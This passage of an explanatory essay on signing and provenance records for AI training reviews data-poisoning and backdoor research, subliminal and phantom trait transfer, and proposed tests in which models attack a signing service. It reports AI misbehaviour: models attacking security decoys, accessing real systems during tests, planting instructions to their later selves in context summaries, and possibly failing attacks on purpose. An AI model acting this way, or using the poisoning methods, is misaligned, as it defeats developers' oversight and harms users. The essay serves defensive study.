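People can still approve the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A second reviewer helps only if they look at the evidence independently. If both reviewers read the same AI-written summary of a code change, a misleading summary could lead both to approve the change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that each step in a series can look acceptable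 even when the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Human approval also works only if it is needed rarely. Two people can carefully examine a new training program once a week, but they can't examine every checkpoint that carefully in a run that saves one each hour. This is a reason to have people approve the policy and the root key, and to leave routine signatures to machines.

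### What developers changed after July 2026

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both published changes to the security of their research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers its response to the July incident. Anthropic was responding partly to its own models accessing real computer systems during tests, although it says most of its general security work came earlier.

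| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standing privileges (access that an account always has) | Reduced them in its research environment | Reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data |
| Isolation | Required virtual machines for untrusted code, with two separate layers of network controls | Blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation |
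| Logs and monitoring | Improved the collection and monitoring of security logs and added sensors to individual machines | Expanded monitoring of individual machines and of internal agents |
| Keys that sign training artifacts | No measure described | No measure described |
| Training records | No measure described | Plans central records by January 1, 2027 |

These changes would make each way of losing control of a key less likely. Fewer standing privileges mean fewer accounts worth taking over, and stronger isolation puts more barriers between an agent and a signing machine. Anthropic now also requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. A signing service would need this to know where its requests come from.

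Faster detection would also shorten the period in which an agent could forge log entries. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. If the monitor catches a break-in immediately, about an hour of entries would be in doubt instead of six or nine days. The drawback is the extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

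OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model family most involved in the incident to restricted storage, removed the other available copies and began rekeying the checkpoints, presumably to encrypt them under new keys. This makes the weights harder to steal or misuse, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a later job could detect that somebody had altered a checkpoint file.

Anthropic has published the measure closest to signing training records. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it has begun signing all its internal token traffic, the small pieces of text that pass to and from its models. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless error. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. Together these could help protect synthetic training data between the model that writes it and the system that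 stores it, though Anthropic doesn't describe that use or say where it keeps the signing keys.

The roadmap also sets a goal of keeping comprehensive, centralised records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, partly to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models haven't manipulated training. A central record would make an investigation much easier than it was for Wijk and colleagues, but it would also be an obvious target. Anthropic doesn't say whether it will protect the records with forward-secure codes, copies outside the company or anything similar.

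Outsiders can't currently tell whether either company's checkpoints and reward records have signatures that its own agents couldn't forge. The companies' silence is weak evidence that they lack such signatures, because Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its signing systems.

OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If that work includes managing signing keys, a model would be authorized to control the signer, so isolating the key from other agents would no longer be enough to protect it.

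### Tests that would settle the question

A developer could test whether a frontier model can defeat a well-built signing service. Existing tests measure something slightly different. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added decoys to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

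That is good news about Astra's willingness to attack under those conditions, but it doesn't show what would happen if Astra tried. To test the signing service, the developer would have to instruct the models to attack it. The models would start with a full description of the design and, as in the step 1,000 example, administrator rights on the training machine and its storage. An attack would succeed if it extracted the key, got a signature on weights the approved program hadn't produced, changed the policy without approval, or altered an old log entry undetected. The developer should count these results separately, because a model that often got signatures it shouldn't have, without ever extracting the key, would point to a problem that better hardware can't fix.

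The test would also need many attackers, working for much longer than the eight hours Kimi K3 had against Training Witnesses. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape from its sandbox before an evaluation, without internet access and under close human supervision. The same precautions would suit this test.

A run of failures would provide only limited reassurance. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, if 1,200 agents each made one attempt during an incident, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

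A model could also fail on purpose when attacking the system, to keep a flaw for later. Developers could partly guard against this by using human experts and other companies' models as attackers, and by planting a known flaw to see whether the model reports it. A single attack that succeeded reproducibly would be much easier to interpret than a failed one, because it would show that the design was unsafe whatever the model's motives.

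## What an authentic record does not show about the data

Even if a signing service prevented any agent from forging a record or altering an old one, the developer would know exactly which data went into a model and in what order, but not whether that data was safe to train on.

Sceptics argue that most harm enters before anyone signs anything, or comes from someone entitled to sign. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can get text into pretraining data through public discussion interfaces, such as the comments under an article. A crawler that hashed and signed such a page would produce an accurate record of poisoned text.

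Digests do stop some attacks on web data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images. The dataset is a list of web addresses, and the attacker changes the images at some of them after the makers have compiled the list. If the makers had published a digest of each image, anyone who downloaded the images later could detect the change.

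Supporters of provenance reply that records make the remaining harm traceable and reversible. Once someone discovers a bad source, the developer can find every model it affected and restore an earlier version. This reply holds if someone does discover the source, which is harder when the poison is a tiny part of the data or looks harmless.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, in a model that otherwise behaves normally. Researchers used to assume that an attacker could plant a backdoor only by controlling a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would require more poisoned examples.

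Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used the standard amount of data for each size, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

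The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes, and trained three models for each setup, for a total of 72.

Success was measured by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was clearly degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' data.

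A person checking the data by hand would probably miss the poisoned documents. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when a 6.9-billion-parameter model was taught to switch from English to German, and when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

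But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the models were small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. A developer gets the full benefit of this advantage only by keeping an exact record of the data.

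Later work has demonstrated a more serious attack, but has not confirmed that 250 documents are enough for it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to four billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

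When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

However, 0.1% of that dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, with a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the higher dose. Those 2,500 documents contained about half a million tokens, close to what the gibberish attack needed. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that making a model take a harmful action requires more poison than making it produce gibberish.

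*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar difference for agents that learn to make hidden tool calls during fine-tuning. In 161 runs, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but backdoors became common at about 1,000. As in the earlier study, adding clean data didn't help prevent them.

### Traits that inspection can't find

A reviewer who came across a page of gibberish would at least recognise that something was wrong. Subliminal learning leaves nothing of the kind to recognise. It occurs when a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data that has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated their experiment with open models:

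1. They gave the teacher a trait with an instruction, such as one telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continued thousands of number sequences.
3. They discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
5. They asked the student about its preferences, and compared it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

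The effect can be large. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, about 78% of one student's answers named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. Preferences for animals transferred less strongly than preferences for politicians, and a few moved in the wrong direction. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service those experiments used.

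The student usually has to share a base model with the teacher. *Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, helps explain why. Its answer to a number puzzle is w₁ + 2w₂, and its preference for owls is 3w₁ + 4w₂.

| Model | Weights | Number answer | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
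| Teacher, after training to like owls | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Student, after training to match the teacher's number answer | (0.22, 0.44) | 1.1 | 2.42 |

Training moved the teacher's weights along (3, 4), the direction that increases its preference for owls fastest. This also changed its number answer. The student copied only the number answer, so its weights moved along (1, 2), the direction that changes that answer fastest. The student's preference for owls also rose, because the preference and the number answer depend on the same weights.

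More generally, if the first direction is g and the second is h, moving the teacher by εg changes its number answer by ε(g · h). Training the student to match that change shifts its liking for owls by ε(g · h)² / |h|², which can't be negative. This guarantee disappears if the student has a different base. For example, if its liking for owls were 3w₁ − 4w₂, the same training would give it a score of −1.1, which represents a dislike of owls.

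Real models have billions of weights and don't behave this simply, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size, which depends heavily on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of using LoRA, and usually faded when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect was typically absent when all the weights were trained.

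Accidental transfer therefore seems less likely in full fine-tuning, where a developer trains all the weights, but a deliberate attacker may have ways to cause it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA when researchers give the teacher its bias by altering its internal activity. *Beyond Owls* reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can transfer as well as preferences.

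Reading the numbers doesn't reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), replacing a teacher's sequences with synthetic ones resampled from the same distribution of numbers kept 40 to 92% of the effect in small models. Much of the signal therefore lies in how often numbers appear across the whole dataset, which a reviewer can't see in any single example.

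Ordinary text can also carry a hidden trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday prompts. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, but student models trained on the rest still came to favour it. The attack worked between different model families and survived all 11 defences tested on the data. One defence gave a model a full explanation of the attack and had it search for the poisoned answers, and another had a model paraphrase every answer.

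Clean data weakened this attack, unlike in the 250-document study. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer therefore can't tell whether a large clean dataset will dilute poison without knowing what kind of attack to expect.

The best evidence for recording which model wrote a dataset comes from Jürß and Liò's *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026). Their method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts the average for clean models' answers to the same prompt, and finds the topics closest to the remainder. It scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the hidden bias (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) when they knew which model had written the data and could use a clean copy of that model, but 0.46 when they had to use other models for comparison. Each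 dataset was entirely poisoned with a single bias, so a mixed dataset would probably be harder to check.

### Authorship labels

When a model writes training data inside a developer's pipeline, the file's signature is valid. The record should also identify the model as the author, because the developer needs to treat the file differently from a person's work.

| The record states | Reason |
|---|---|
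| Which checkpoint wrote the data, and its base model | Traits pass most easily between models with the same base |
| The instructions the model had at the time | A short instruction was enough to create the teacher that loved owls |
| Which models ranked or filtered the data | A model can pass on a trait by choosing among existing examples |
| What people changed | A person who only approved the data is not its author |

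*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method of the kind in the third row. The method scores existing pairs of answers by how well they agree with a biased teacher, and keeps the ones that agree most. Humans could have written every sentence in the resulting dataset, and the bias would come only from the selection.

The system that runs a model should label text as model-written when the model generates it. If the model labelled its own work, or if the label came from the account that saved the file, a coding agent working under an engineer's account could pass its data off as human-written. The signatures that Anthropic now puts on its internal token traffic might provide evidence for this label. Nobody can tell whether a person or a model wrote most web pages, so those should be labelled "unknown".

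A label is useful only if the system that reads the data has a rule for using it. A developer might refuse to train a model on data from another checkpoint of the same base model until somebody has compared that data with a clean copy's answers. It might also hold back everything written by a checkpoint under investigation. Using a teacher from another family would block the simplest kind of subliminal learning, but "Phantom Transfer" shows that this isn't enough.

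Context summaries need a different rule. In the cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model wrote instructions to its later self into genuine summaries. The software that starts the next context could take the developer's instructions from the signed original each time and present the summary only as the model's notes about its progress. If the notes contained an instruction to ignore the developer, that would be a clear reason to reject them. A model can still follow text labelled as notes, so their contents would also need to be checked. A grader could use the same label to treat a test report from the model's own environment as the model's claim.

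### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, warned that an authentic tool can still be untrustworthy. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a machine can run.

*Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* describes how Thompson corrupted a compiler in two stages. He first altered it so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way in for him. He then made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new compiler it produced. The alterations no longer needed to appear in the source, so someone could read all of it, find nothing wrong, compile it and get another corrupted compiler. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

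David Wheeler developed a way to detect the attack, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presents as his doctoral thesis. The checker needs the suspect compiler's source and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare this second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

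The program from step 1 will differ from the suspect compiler because two compilers rarely translate code identically. But the two programs should do the same job, so they should produce identical output from the same source. If the files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. This assumes that compiling is exactly repeatable, that the suspect compiler was built from that same source, and that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trap, though it can have other faults.

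A model that writes training data for its successor resembles Thompson's compiler, because it can pass on a trait through data that looks clean. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long such a trait can last. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy on those sequences. Each new copy wrote the sequences used to train the next, for ten generations.

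The first model mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first student, the trait lost about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three starting models because those models produced plenty of usable sequences, so the trait might die out sooner in other lineages.

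When the researchers removed Qwen's default instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but a measurement of their internal activity still detected a preference for them. A developer that tested only the models' answers would have concluded that the preference was gone.

Models are less dangerous than Thompson's compiler in that they don't copy a trait perfectly every time, as the compiler did with its trap. But nobody had to design a mechanism for the trait to copy itself, which makes models more dangerous in that respect. A model might preserve a trait better if it chose its data for that purpose, but these experiments didn't test that.

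Wheeler's check doesn't carry over to training data. If a developer had a second, unrelated model write the data, the student would end up with different weights even if both teachers were sound, and there is no correct set of weights to compare them with. The developer could instead compare the two students' behaviour and investigate any differences, but the students might behave alike because both teachers had learned from the same poisoned web pages. Having the original teacher write the data again wouldn't help, for the same reason that recompiling with Thompson's compiler doesn't.

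The analogy is closest where agents write or handle the software that builds the next model. Developers can apply Wheeler's method directly to the compilers in their training systems. Thompson warned that other programs that process programs, and hardware microcode, could contain the same kind of backdoor. TEEs depend on that microcode.

### A bad source at step 80,000

An example makes it easier to judge the reply that provenance makes harm reversible. Suppose a training run will take 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 5,000. At step 80,000, somebody discovers that an attacker has been planting poisoned posts on a forum that is used as training data. The developer has recorded every example's source and batch.

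The records show that the forum's text first entered training at step 31,000, and that the model has seen about one poisoned post every 100 steps since. The six checkpoints up to step 30,000 are therefore unaffected, while the ten from step 35,000 to step 80,000 were trained on poisoned posts.

The developer also has to find everything made from those ten. Suppose one team built a coding assistant from the step-60,000 checkpoint. The assistant is easy to find because its record lists that checkpoint as an ingredient. Another team used the step-50,000 checkpoint to write practice problems, then trained a second model on them. That model wasn't trained on the forum's text or built from the affected weights, so only the authorship label on the problems connects it to the attack.

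The developer then has to decide where to restart. The times below assume that the whole run takes 47 days, like Olmo 3's.

| Restart from | Poisoned posts already seen | Steps to repeat | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | 0 | 50,000 | About 24 days |
| Step 40,000 | 90 | 40,000 | About 19 days |
| Step 80,000, without the forum | 490 | 0 | None |

The experiments by Souly and colleagues would be a poor reason to risk using step 40,000 to save five days. In those experiments, 100 documents weren't enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the developer may not know what this attacker wanted the model to do.

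A developer that continued from step 80,000 would be relying on clean training to remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming a model called Pythia from a checkpoint halfway through its training and giving it the language-switching backdoor. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. This weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A developer that didn't know the trigger would also have no simple way to tell when the backdoor was gone.

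Step 30,000 is therefore the best choice if the developer can accept the delay. Before restarting, the developer should search the rest of the training data for copies of the poisoned posts. If another website had reposted one and the model had trained on it at step 12,000, the last unaffected checkpoint would be from step 10,000.

To restart, the developer needs the saved position in the data, an approved dataset root that excludes the forum, and an exception to the signing service's policy. It should also keep the step-80,000 checkpoint away from other jobs, so that investigators can compare it with the retrained model and work out what the attacker was trying to do.

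Without the records, the developer would have to choose between restarting from step 0 and trusting weights it couldn't check. The records save 30,000 steps, or about two weeks. They wouldn't have helped anyone notice the forum sooner. A rollback also can't recall weights that people have downloaded or undo a command that a backdoored agent has run.
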